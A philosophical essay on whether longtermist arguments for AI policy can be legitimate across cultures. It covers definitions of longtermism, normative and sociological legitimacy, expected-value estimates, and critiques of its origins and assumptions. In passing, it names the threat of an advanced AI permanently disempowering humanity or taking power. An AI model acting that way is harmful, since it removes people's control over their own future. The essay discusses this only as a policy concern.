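# Does longtermist reasoning about AI carry legitimacy across cultures?

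## Longtermism, future orientation and legitimacy defined

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its defenders worry above all about events that could end human history or permanently set its course, and they count advanced artificial intelligence (AI) among the possible causes. Rules that governments adopt for that reason would bind people worldwide today, partly for the sake of people who will live centuries or millennia from now. Societies differ in how they think about the future and what they believe the living owe their descendants. Whether they could all accept such rules, and whether they should, depends partly on the meaning of "longtermism", "future orientation" and "legitimacy", each of which writers use in more than one sense.

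### Longtermism and its priorities for AI

The short definition comes from *What We Owe the Future* (2022), in which the philosopher William MacAskill presented the idea to a general audience. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, contrast its much longer time scale with the decades typically meant in familiar appeals for long-range thinking about climate change or poverty. Plant points out in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* that MacAskill's subtitle is "A million-year view".

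Longtermists differ in how far ahead they look. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) separate "full" longtermism, which covers millions or billions of years, from a "medium" version that they find in the work of economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen thinks the yearly risk of extinction is high enough that people more than a few thousand years away will probably never exist, so he gives their interests much less weight.

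Strong longtermism goes further. It is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most consequential choices today. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, give it an exact form. They let the far future begin a surprisingly long time after the decision, say 100 years, and then make two claims about the most important decisions that people now face:

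- Every option that comes close to being the best overall also comes close to being the best for the far future.
- Every option that comes close to being the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

The decisions Greaves and MacAskill have in mind include how a society should spend money that can go to any cause, and which career a person should choose. "Good" here means the good one can expect given the information available at the time. They think the far-future benefits on offer are many times larger than the near-term ones, though they do not think the near-term ones are small. This thesis is about the value of options, and they also defend a companion thesis about what we ought to do.

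The difference between longtermism and strong longtermism matters when considering other societies. A government could accept longtermism and still put hunger first in this year's budget, because longtermism allows for other key priorities besides the far future. Strong longtermism would allow that budget only if relieving hunger were also close to the best thing for the far future. The two views also differ in what they assume about moral equality. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that distant future people already have rights against us as "expected persons", but weaker rights than living people have against one another. On his account, this ranking is compatible with longtermism but not with strong longtermism. If he is right, a tradition that puts the living ahead of remote descendants need not reject longtermism outright.

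An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss can occur even if people survive. Schmidt and Barrett mention a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and an advanced AI that permanently disempowers humanity. They avoid the term in their own argument because it is hard to distinguish an existential risk from a lesser but lasting change in humanity's course.

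For AI, the most obvious longtermist priority is to prevent extinction. Another is to prevent what longtermists call lock-in, where one group's power or one set of values becomes permanent. Schmidt and Barrett describe two routes to lock-in. The first, which worries the economist Bryan Caplan, is that AI surveillance, perhaps combined with life-extending technology, might allow a dictator to hold power for a very long time. The second is that an AI system might become so powerful that its initial goals govern everything afterwards. Proposals to slow the development of the most capable systems, or to keep them under human control, are meant to guard against both extinction and lock-in.

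Longtermists warn against lock-in, in which one set of values becomes permanent, so they have their own reason to take disagreement between societies seriously. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that people who are unsure which values are correct should be wary of making any of them permanent, and that free societies are less likely to do so. A longtermist who wanted one culture's priorities to decide for everyone would be risking lock-in.

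### Four meanings of future orientation

People often call one society more "future-oriented" than another. The term describes how much people or societies plan for, save for and value the future, and it covers at least four different things.

Patience is the willingness to wait for a larger reward for oneself, such as more money next year instead of less money today. Planning is a social norm to the extent that members of a group expect one another to plan and save, and reward those who do. Long-term orientation, a term popularized by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, is a dimension on which researchers score national cultures; a high score is associated with values such as thrift and perseverance. Intergenerational concern is moral concern for people who will live after us, which someone can have without being patient in their own affairs. Researchers measure these things in different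 ways, from choices about money to questions about values, so interpreting a ranking of countries requires knowing which measure produced it.

A survey of patience can be a poor guide to who might accept a sacrifice for distant generations. Suppose a woman puts a fifth of her salary into a pension every month for forty years. She is patient. She also lives under a strong planning norm, since her neighbours save too and would think less of her if she stopped, and she admires thrift and persistence, as people do in cultures with a high long-term orientation. She would score high on three of the four measures, but she cares nothing for people born in 2200, so longtermism doesn't appeal to her. Her cousin spends his wages within the week and has no pension, but he would never sell the family's land, because he thinks it belongs as much to people not yet born as to him. The survey would rank her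 above him, even though he is the one who might accept the sacrifice.

In real cases, too, people can care about the future even where institutions do little long-term planning. Mubarak (2025), in *Longtermism and Global AI Governance*, writes as a community builder in Nigeria, where he discussed longtermism with followers of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The idea that our actions shape the lives of people we will never meet especially resonated with him because he came to it from a place where institutions often struggle to plan even a decade ahead. This is one man's testimony, and he was already sympathetic, but it is a reason not to read a lack of planning as a lack of concern.

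A moral horizon is the number of generations ahead to which a person or tradition holds that duties extend. Someone who feels strongly bound to their grandchildren but hardly at all to anyone later has real intergenerational concern with a short horizon. People born in 2200 are in the far future as Greaves and MacAskill define it, but they are near on a million-year view. So evidence that people everywhere care about their grandchildren would only partly support longtermism. One would still need to know how many generations ahead that concern extends, and how much people would give up for the most distant generations it covers.

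### Legitimacy as a right and as a belief

Legitimacy belongs to institutions and the decisions they make. An argument can be sound or unsound, but it has no legitimacy of its own because it does not govern anyone. The question of whether longtermist reasoning about AI carries legitimacy is therefore about the policies people defend with it, such as a treaty that limits the training of very large models or an agency with the power to inspect data centres.

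*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) draws the standard distinction between normative and sociological legitimacy. An institution has normative legitimacy when it has the right to rule, and sociological legitimacy when people widely believe that it has this right. More broadly, an institution or policy has normative legitimacy when, by moral standards, it has a right to be accepted, and sociological legitimacy when the people affected believe that it has that right. The sociological idea goes back to Max Weber, who traced such belief to tradition, faith in particular rulers, or trust in legality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). Weber thought that an order resting on such belief was more stable than one resting on self-interest or habit.

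Either kind of legitimacy can exist without the other. Imagine a country in which a large majority votes to strip a religious minority of its property. Most citizens believe that their parliament had every right to pass the law, but the vote does not give the state a right to persecute anyone. Now suppose an international body imposes sanctions until the parliament repeals the law. The sanctions may be legitimate even though the majority is furious about them. Buchanan and Keohane use the case of a persecuting majority to show that a democratic people's right to govern itself has limits.

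AI companies show a milder version of the same gap. A company that publishes its safety tests may win considerable public trust. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, grant that such companies may strengthen accountability and transparency, but argue that they currently lack the right kind of authority to make global AI governance democratic.

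Both kinds of legitimacy matter because a rule that nobody believes in tends to fail, however well justified it is morally. Buchanan and Keohane point out that self-interest is a weak support for an international institution, because interests change. A state that regards an institution as legitimate has a reason to follow even the rules it dislikes. Such support would matter a great deal for a limit on AI development that had to last for decades, through changes of government and periods when breaking it looked profitable.

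Buchanan and Keohane also require less of a legitimate institution than of a just one. People disagree about what justice requires, and if each person supported only institutions they considered fully just, they could never jointly support any. A workable standard must be acceptable to people with quite different moral starting points. It must still rule out serious wrongs, so an institution that persists in violating the least controversial human rights is not legitimate. It follows that a global AI agency could be legitimate even if most people had never heard of longtermism, and that an agency acting on longtermism could lack the right to rule even if longtermism were true.

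The political scientists Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, argue that writers on AI governance often treat it as a means of avoiding bad outcomes and securing good ones, and so overlook how decisions are made. They hold that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and they conclude that much existing global AI governance lacks important properties needed for legitimacy. In *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (2026), they ask what should be under legitimate control, who should have a say, and how legitimate governance should come about. The longtermist argument is mostly about outcomes, so even a very good version of it leaves open who should have a say.

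The political theorist Ross Mittiga argues that emergencies can legitimize measures that would be illegitimate in normal times, and he applies this to climate change. Schmidt and Barrett observe that longtermists could extend the argument to AI if the stakes are high enough. They are doubtful about this extension, and I think their doubts are well placed.

They are doubtful, with good reason. Most theorists agree that a state can lose legitimacy by behaving very badly, but few agree that it can gain legitimacy by doing enough good. A permanent state of emergency would also probably lead to the lock-in that longtermists fear.

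### Public justification

Public justification is the account of normative legitimacy that bears most directly on disagreement between cultures. It requires that a policy be defensible by reasons that people with different reasonable outlooks can accept. Schmidt and Barrett list it beside two rival accounts, which base legitimacy on the consent of the governed or on a fair democratic procedure. They find a stark tension between longtermism and all three accounts, since citizens do not generally consent to, vote for or agree with longtermist priorities.

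How hard the requirement is to meet depends on what people have to agree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a consensus version from a convergence version. The consensus version requires reasons for the policy that all reasonable people can be expected to endorse, while the convergence version requires only that they can all endorse the policy, each for their own reasons. For example, one person might support a treaty limiting the most capable AI systems because she fears for her own life, another because he believes he holds the earth in trust for his descendants, and a third because she distrusts the companies. Their support satisfies the convergence version, but it satisfies the consensus version only if there is also some reason for the treaty that all of them can endorse.

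Where moral and religious outlooks differ widely, a consensus requirement either rules out nearly all policies or relies on a very narrow idea of who counts as reasonable. Convergence is easier to reach, but agreement on a treaty may end with the first dispute over its purpose. Some philosophers, including David Enoch, question whether legitimacy requires public justification at all.

The political theorist David Beetham took a position between Weber's and the purely moral one. He held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of the beliefs of the people subject to it. If he is right, a society's beliefs about its descendants help determine whether a longtermist policy is legitimate there, not just whether it will be popular.

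### Whose acceptance counts

Buchanan and Keohane argue that the agreement of governments, the simplest test of legitimacy across borders, is not enough to make an institution legitimate. A government that abuses its own citizens has no legitimacy to give an institution by signing a treaty, and a weak state may sign because staying out would do it too much harm. Buchanan and Keohane presume an institution illegitimate without the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, but they note that many of the people it affects live outside those states.

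The philosopher Tyler John argues that rulers are answerable to future people too, because whatever makes them answerable to the living, such as coercion or domination, also exists between us and later generations. Ludvig Beckman replies that we cannot rule people who are free to repeal our laws. If John is right, legitimacy might require longtermist institutions. The dispute concerns only normative legitimacy, since researchers can survey only the beliefs of living people.

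Countries, cultures and ethical traditions are different units, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to another. Nigeria has large Muslim and Christian populations, and Muslims in Nigeria and Indonesia live in very different cultures. We therefore cannot draw conclusions about Islam from Indonesia's average score for patience, or infer from a passage of scripture what Indonesians would accept from an AI treaty. A national AI strategy is evidence of what a government chose to publish, which may differ from what its citizens think.

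There are three main views on whether longtermist AI priorities can be legitimate across cultures. On one view, people in most societies already care about distant descendants, and longtermism only applies that concern to AI. On another, the priorities reflect the outlook of a small, mostly Western group that has no authority to present them as humanity's own. Others would defend the same policies on different grounds, chiefly with a present-generation justification, which counts only a policy's effects on people alive now.

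## The case that concern for the far future is already shared

People who think that most societies already share longtermist concern usually start from an argument about how many people the future may hold. The argument is short, and longtermists think its last premise follows from the other three:

1. People count equally whenever they live.
2. The future may hold vastly more people than the present.
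3. Choices about AI now can predictably affect how that future goes.
4. So those effects deserve priority.

### The premises and a worked example

In a newspaper essay, MacAskill defends the first premise with the example of a hiker who leaves a broken bottle on a trail, where a child later cuts herself on the glass. He argues that it makes no difference whether this happens next week or a century from now. Economists would call this a zero rate of pure time preference, which means that nobody's welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. Greaves and MacAskill report near-consensus on this among moral philosophers. Economists are more divided, with 38% agreeing in a survey of discounting specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite.

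They offer a range of estimates for the second premise. They get the lowest by assuming that humanity stays on Earth, never creates conscious digital beings and lasts about a million years, as a mammal species might. With 10 billion births a century for 10,000 centuries, that makes 100 trillion future lives (10¹⁴). Their main estimate, which allows for space settlement and digital minds, is ten billion times higher (10²⁴).

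The third premise needs more defence, because the effects of most choices fade. Greaves and MacAskill look for exceptions in what they call persistent states, conditions that, once entered, would last extremely long. Extinction is the clearest case. An action that changes the odds of entering one such state rather than another has effects that last as long as the states do. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that technology has created new sources of extinction risk, including AI.

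In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. During those years, people would face decisions that are hard to reverse, such as who commands automated armies and how to keep AI systems from taking power. Some preparations, including agreements to share power, would work only if people made them beforehand. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill also disputes the common view that extinction is the only outcome whose effects would not fade.

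Suppose a government programme could lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. It would almost certainly make no difference, but there would be a one-in-a-million chance that it prevented extinction and allowed 100 trillion future people to live. Averaged over all the possibilities, the programme would save 100 million lives (100 trillion multiplied by one in a million).

### Which premise matters most

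The result seems to come from the size of the future, but it depends just as much on the one in a million, which the example simply assumes. Greaves and MacAskill try to estimate such figures by asking how much good $100 would do. Spent on bednets against malaria, it saves about 0.025 lives in the near future, since saving one life costs around $4,000. These are their estimates for three ways of protecting the far future, in lives saved or the equivalent:

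| Use of $100 | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ future lives | If 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

In the last column, the future is the same size in every row and everyone in it counts equally. Yet bednets do hundreds of times more good than the search for asteroids and slightly more than pandemic preparation, while work on AI does 4,000 times more good than bednets. The differences between the rows come entirely from the third premise.

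The AI figures also have the least evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill say no hard quantitative evidence exists. They start from expert judgements that put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%, and lower this to 0.1% to be cautious. They then estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of these catastrophes. Together these guesses imply that the spending would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. Someone who put both numbers at 0.001% would conclude that $100 spent on AI saves only 0.001 lives, and would buy bednets instead. Greaves and MacAskill think such pessimism is unreasonable, but they admit the issue is contentious.

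Their estimate also dates from 2021, when the only major foundation they knew of that focused on the problem was Open Philanthropy, which spent less than $30 million a year on it. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) puts that foundation's funding for AI safety research at $336 million. The next billion dollars may well achieve less than the first.

The first premise is essential too. Suppose a society gives a life 1% less weight for each year of delay. With 100 million births a year, all future lives together then count as much as about 10 billion present lives, so cutting extinction risk by one in a million is worth as much as saving 10,000 people today. By Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, that cut would cost $100 million, which could save 25,000 people if spent on bednets instead.

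The argument can survive a much smaller future. Schmidt and Barrett point out that preventing extinction now achieves little in the very long run if the danger stays high afterwards. Longtermists who look millions of years ahead therefore need the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk will become very low once humanity gets through the next century or so. If every later century instead brought a one in ten chance of extinction, humanity could expect about ten more centuries, with 100 billion births. The same cut in risk would then save 100,000 lives, a thousandth of the original figure but still four times what bednets would achieve. According to a *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad thinks that leading models leave out morally relevant considerations and so inflate the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude.

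Someone who accepts the first three premises can reach the fourth only by letting a small chance of an enormous benefit outweigh a smaller but certain one. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving a thousand people for sure and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times more lives in expectation, but whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the thousand die. Greaves and MacAskill regard this step as one of the likelier places for their argument to fail.

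They reply that the chances are not so tiny when a whole society acts. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody thinks wearing a helmet is fanatical. They estimate that spending $1 billion on AI has ten times that chance of preventing a catastrophe. This is a good reply if the estimate is roughly right, so the argument depends again on the third premise.

### The argument from correctness

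Even if all four premises are true, that alone may not make AI policies based on them legitimate. In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2007) defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command. Knowing what people should do does not give anyone that power, and he calls the belief that it does the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors know more than their patients, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

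If true beliefs were enough to confer authority, the followers of the true religion, whichever it is, could rule everyone else, including people who sincerely thought that religion false. Estlund would disregard an objection from someone who wants to dominate another race, but he thinks a view can be mistaken and still be reasonable enough to block a justification for coercion. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he argued on this basis against giving economists extra votes, because even if he and his opponent agreed that economists know best, other reasonable citizens could doubt it.

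People can easily have reasonable doubts about longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill themselves list the cost-effectiveness figures among the weakest points in their case, along with the handling of tiny probabilities and of our ignorance about the distant future. A farmer in Kenya or a judge in Brazil who refuses to be governed by those figures is neither vicious nor irrational.

Other philosophers give expertise a larger role, though this doesn't help longtermists much. Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that expertise can be a ground of legitimate authority, but that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has robust enough expertise. The effect of AI policy on people a thousand years from now is surely one of these issues. Viehoff adds in *Authority and Expertise* that in a society with many outlooks, citizens who have reason to follow experts may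 have reason to follow different ones. This seems even more likely for citizens of different societies.

Longtermists can answer with John Halstead's argument, which Schmidt and Barrett cite, that nearly all major theories of democracy allow better outcomes to outweigh democratic procedure when the moral stakes are very high. But people who reject the third premise do not believe that AI policy has such stakes for the far future, so overriding their objections on that basis assumes what they dispute.

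Longtermists would do better to argue that they are right without also claiming the authority to rule. Estlund's own theory allows this. He compares democracy to a jury, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right verdict. A jury that decided by tossing a coin would not have that authority. Longtermists could argue that a parliament makes worse decisions if it never considers extinction, and could press it to hold hearings and commission forecasts. They would then be offering evidence to people who already have the authority to decide.

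Longtermists may not need much more than this shared concern for the future. Greaves and MacAskill say that one ought to choose what is nearly best for the far future when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifices are comparatively minor and no serious moral constraint stands in the way. They deny that their view would justify atrocities. Most of what they defend is a way of spending money, and elected governments already have wide discretion over budgets. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) observe in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case concerns only a small set of risks and choices. A finance ministry can fund AI safety research on that basis without claiming unusual authority, but a worldwide ban on training large models would need much more justification.

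### The argument from affected interests

Longtermists can also ask whether the living can legitimately decide alone. Some democratic theorists defend the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have influence over it or be represented in it. Emmelhainz concludes in *Intergenerational Legitimacy* that political decisions are at least partly illegitimate when made without accounting for their effects on future generations. In UKrant's *Andreas Schmidt takes the long view*, the philosopher Andreas Schmidt complains that future generations are the vast majority of people in history, yet have no vote or representation on matters such as nuclear weapons.

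The principle of affected interests is harder to apply to people who do not exist yet. Schmidt and Barrett raise the non-identity problem: our choices affect who will be born as well as how well they will live. A treaty that slowed AI for twenty years would change where people worked and whom they met. After a few generations, the population would be made up of different people, so it is unclear whom the treaty would have benefited. Extinction is a harder case still, because it would leave no future people whose interests had been ignored. The principle therefore supports preventing a permanent AI dictatorship, which future people would have to live under, much more strongly than it supports preventing extinction, the priority that longtermists stress most.

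Unborn people also cannot authorise anyone to act for them. They cannot vote or dismiss a representative who serves them badly, so someone alive today would have to speak for them, and that person might be wrong. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to help the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. A guardian appointed now for future generations might be just as sure that those generations would want AI to advance slowly, or as fast as possible.

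The problem is worse because future people outnumber the living by more than 10,000 to one, even on the lowest estimate. If each of them had a vote and someone else cast it for them, the living would always be outvoted, and whoever cast those votes would govern the world.

A longtermist can reply that we do not ignore babies just because they cannot vote. Courts appoint guardians for them, and nobody thinks a guardian has usurped power because the child did not choose one. The comparison is fair, but it supports only giving future people's interests a hearing, which is a weaker and more plausible demand than giving them a vote. Schmidt mentions a third chamber of the Dutch parliament that would check whether laws are fit for the future, and an ombudsperson, an office that Wales already has. Hungary and Israel also had such offices but abolished them, which suggests that the offices' authority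 came from living voters and politicians, who could take it back.

Giving future generations a hearing doesn't settle how much the living would have to give up. Schmidt, in *The Freedom of Future People*, thinks that liberals should accept some restrictions on people's freedom today to secure the freedom of later generations, for example to limit climate change. He doesn't expect these restrictions to require excessive sacrifices, because present and future freedom largely require the same things. If he is right, an office for future generations would seldom need to override the living, so it would need less authority of its own.

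### The argument from shared concern

Neither difficulty would matter so much if ordinary people already agreed with longtermists. The legal scholars Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter say they do, in the abstract. *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes their surveys of more than 500 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world and more than 1,000 American adults. Respondents rated, from 0 to 100, how much the law protects various groups and how much it should. For people in the far future, the desired level was roughly two and a half to three times the level they thought existed. This gap was larger than for any other group, including animals and the environment, and it appeared among both liberals and conservatives. Martínez and Winter call legal longtermism "a democratic mandate".

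That goes well beyond their evidence. The scale from 0 to 100 let respondents ask for more protection for everyone without taking any from anyone. The level they wanted for people in the far future was about the level they thought present people already had. That is a lot of concern, and good evidence that many people accept something like the first premise, but it doesn't show that they would put people in the far future ahead of people alive today.

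The legal academics were also less confident about longer horizons. While 74.5% agreed that the law could feasibly and predictably influence the future at least 100 years from now, 40.9% agreed for 1,000 years from now, which was still more than disagreed. If fewer than half of a group that works with the law think it can influence the future that far ahead, longtermists can hardly treat the third premise as common sense.

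Martínez and Winter (2023), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations*, report that support for this protection does not depend on gender, culture or politics. However, their respondents were American adults and academics at English-speaking universities, who do not represent the world's cultures. Researchers have also surveyed people in ten countries about rights for future people, which is a better test of how widely the concern is shared.

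National constitutions provide some evidence from outside the English-speaking world. Martínez and Winter cite research that found references to future generations in roughly a third of the constitutions in force. Of these, 62% mention them alongside or in connection with the environment and 35% in connection with natural resources, while 22% mention them on their own. Constitutions may not reflect what citizens believe, but their drafters were often thinking about land, water and minerals that one generation passes to the next. A person can want to leave a clean river to whoever lives beside it without thinking it would be a tragedy if fewer people ever lived there.

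MacAskill's broken bottle example has a similar limitation. Picking up the glass takes the hiker almost no effort. Suppose he also meets an injured man and has time only to help him down the mountain or to clear the trail, which thousands of children will use over the coming centuries. Many people would help the man, and they could do so while believing that a child's cut matters just as much if it happens later. They may think that someone in front of them has a special claim to their help, or that small harms to many people do not together outweigh a grave harm to one.

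Some critics of longtermism reason in much the same way. Loi and colleagues, who write for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, accept that future people matter and that we should act to ensure a decent world for them. They object to multiplying a small probability by a nearly unlimited number of lives, because any present concern, including human rights, then looks trivial. They are criticizing strong longtermism, and other longtermists could agree with much of what they say. But their position shows that someone can sincerely care about future generations and still reject the fourth premise.

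Longtermists can answer that they don't need all of that premise. Most people may give distant descendants only some weight, and there may be a limit to what anyone must sacrifice for them, but Greaves and MacAskill think it implausible that society is anywhere near such a limit. If they are right, people with ordinary concern for their descendants already have a reason to support more spending on AI safety, and perhaps an office to represent future generations. This limited version of longtermism has the best claim to rest on values that people already hold.

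Shared concern for the far future would not support every policy that longtermists propose. A research budget costs each taxpayer very little, whereas a long halt to AI development could deprive a poor country of medicines and income that it badly needs. Greaves and MacAskill argue that individuals could give up more for the far future without reaching the limit of what can be asked of them, but they specify that they mean people in rich countries. The critics who call longtermist priorities culturally narrow ask who devised them, who would bear the burden and who would have the power to impose them.

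## The case that longtermist AI priorities are culturally narrow

Critics who call longtermist AI priorities culturally narrow usually make several complaints at once. Four of them need separating, because they have different consequences for legitimacy:

- **Origin:** the ideas come from a small group of people in a few rich countries.
- **Content:** the ideas depend on contested ideals, such as maximising total welfare or fulfilling "humanity's potential".
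- **Burden:** poor people alive today would pay for benefits to people who may never exist.
- **Power:** a few funders and AI companies gain by deciding which risks everyone else discusses.

Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the rest. For instance, they might think the cause is sound but its funders have too much influence over it.

### Where the ideas come from

The best figures on where longtermists live are for effective altruism, the movement in which longtermism took shape. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* found that 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom and 32% elsewhere in Europe. The remaining 20% lived in the rest of the world, including Canada and Australia. About 7% of all respondents lived in low- and middle-income countries, which are home to more than four-fifths of humanity, and about half of that 7% lived in Brazil,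 India, China and the Philippines. These figures are only a rough guide to who holds longtermist views, because people chose whether to answer the survey and not all effective altruists are longtermists, but no plausible correction would make the group resemble the world's population.

The ideas also have a narrow history. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) traces them to Silicon Valley's transhumanists, who hoped that technology would overcome ageing and other limits of the human body. Nick Bostrom joined one of their mailing lists as a graduate student and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. He coined the term "existential risk" in 2002. MacAskill coined "longtermism" in 2017 for a view that people at Bostrom's Oxford institute were already promoting.

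The narrow origin of these ideas doesn't make them false. The germ theory of disease came largely from a few European laboratories, but a health ministry in Lagos can still legitimately act on it by chlorinating water. The critics mostly agree. Cremer and Kemp say in *Democratising Risk* (2024) that an unrepresentative view may still be right. Crary says in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) that her objections do not rest on the fact that white men at an elite university developed the view. She works in New York, so rejecting arguments because they come from the West would mean rejecting hers too.

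Scientists anywhere can test germ theory, though, whereas nobody can run an experiment on what people owe the future. Philosophers test such views largely against their own intuitions and one another's objections, so a group whose members lead similar lives may miss objections that would be obvious to people elsewhere. In one thought experiment, MacAskill asks readers to imagine living through every human life, past and future, and to consider what they would then want people to do now. In *AI and the falling sky*, the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) reply that longtermism's main spokespeople are not diverse enough to represent all humanity.

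A narrow cultural origin is a reason to look harder for mistakes in these priorities, but it doesn't make them normatively illegitimate. It can damage their sociological legitimacy, because people may distrust a rule they think foreigners devised for them, whatever its merits. They may trust it more if people in their own country adopt the ideas behind it and argue for them.

Some African writers already do this for catastrophic AI risk. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and Cass-Beggs urge poorer countries to pay attention to the most advanced systems. Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, which supports African researchers, but is also affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to set up. That affiliation can't show that the argument is wrong, so a critic who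 used it to explain the argument away would repeat the germ-theory mistake.

*The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, by an organiser of AI safety courses in Nigeria, reports that most participants had never come across the idea of catastrophic AI risk in this form. The organiser objects that Africans are missing from the discussion, which is a reason to widen it rather than drop it. Other Africans want a different discussion. EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) describes a webinar whose organisers set existential threats aside and asked what safety means in Africa and whose safety is at stake. Neither longtermists nor their critics can claim to speak for Africans in general.

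### What the ideas assume

Cremer and Kemp criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they consider by far the most influential in the study of existential risk. It combines transhumanism and strong longtermism with total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the sum of everyone's welfare.

Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. If people lived in peace and equality for the next billion years without harming the planet, but never advanced much beyond today's technology, that future would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think, surely rightly, that many people would find this strange.

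Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, seems more neutral. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then take its time deciding what its potential is, which he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp object that we cannot tell what would destroy our potential until we have some idea of what it is. For example, Ord's category includes a permanent return to life without farming, but people who care most about virtue or equality might not consider that a catastrophe.

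The same disagreement arises over AI. Someone who thinks humanity's potential lies in overcoming its biological limits may see a permanent ban on superhuman AI as a disaster, while someone with more modest hopes may see it as common sense. Loi and colleagues therefore speak of an "illusion of neutrality". Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a policy focused on preventing it looks impartial, even when it leaves out dignity and justice because these are hard to put into a formula.

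The media scholar Asher Kessler (2024), in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, argues that longtermists also have an unusual view of history. Believers in progress look to the past for proof that life keeps getting better, and they see the present as one stage among many. In what the historian François Hartog calls presentism, people expect a catastrophic future and have lost hope of changing it. Longtermists believe they can prevent catastrophe, and they think the present is uniquely important because so much future value depends on it. Kessler argues that this view gives the past hardly any moral weight.

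One of Kessler's examples is the Codrington plantation in Barbados, where the labour of enslaved people enriched All Souls College, Oxford. A descendant of those people may think the college owes them something for what happened there. If only future effects count, the history creates no debt, and the college should pay only if paying would do more good than any other use of the money. Indigenous writers who describe catastrophes their peoples have already suffered raise a related objection.

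Kessler is right about a longtermism based only on consequences. But Greaves and MacAskill make an exception for serious moral constraints, and a debt for past wrongs could be such a constraint.

Jecker and colleagues call utilitarianism a characteristically Western philosophy. They say many other traditions begin from a person's relationships, and they read the African ethic of ubuntu as permitting some partiality towards people alive now. But "Western" isn't quite the right word, because total utilitarianism is a minority view in the West too. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Outside the West, the followers of Mozi in ancient China defended impartial concern for everyone's benefit.

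Longtermists can give up the idea that extinction is wrong because it would prevent future lives, and still keep much of their programme. Cremer and Kemp mention the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause instead. They accept that people with many different values have reason to worry about extinction, but they doubt that many of those values also support longtermist concern for the deep future.

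Crary rejects the weaker forms of longtermism along with the strong one. She thinks longtermists of every kind assume they can measure wellbeing from an abstract "point of view of the universe". This may be true of the best-known longtermists, but the weaker forms don't require that assumption. A woman who wants people to be speaking her language in a thousand years could consider the long-term future a key moral priority without adding up anyone's wellbeing.

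The objection to content therefore defeats only some policies. Suppose a government took large risks to build superhuman AI sooner because trillions of digital people might one day live happily in other galaxies. By the standard of public justification, that policy would lack normative legitimacy, because reasonable people can reject the ideal behind it. It would probably also lack sociological legitimacy once people understood the reasoning. The objection is much weaker against a policy to prevent extinction, since people can support that policy for many different reasons.

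### Who would pay

In her 2023 article, Crary objects most strongly to how longtermists rank dangers. Climate change is already killing people and driving them from their homes, and the harm falls disproportionately on racialised and Indigenous groups made vulnerable by past injustices. Ord and MacAskill think climate change is less likely than AI or engineered pathogens to cause extinction, so they treat it as less urgent. Crary calls this ranking callous, whatever the intentions behind it.

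Longtermist reasoning can also count against poor people more directly. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, the philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He reasoned that people in rich countries are more innovative and productive, so saving them does more for the future. He later added a note denying that their lives are worth more in themselves and saying that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first. Crary replies that Beckstead has not disavowed the reasoning. She has a point, because the longtermist argument's initial premise that everyone counts equally gives poor people little protection if most of the value of saving someone comes from what that person does for future generations.

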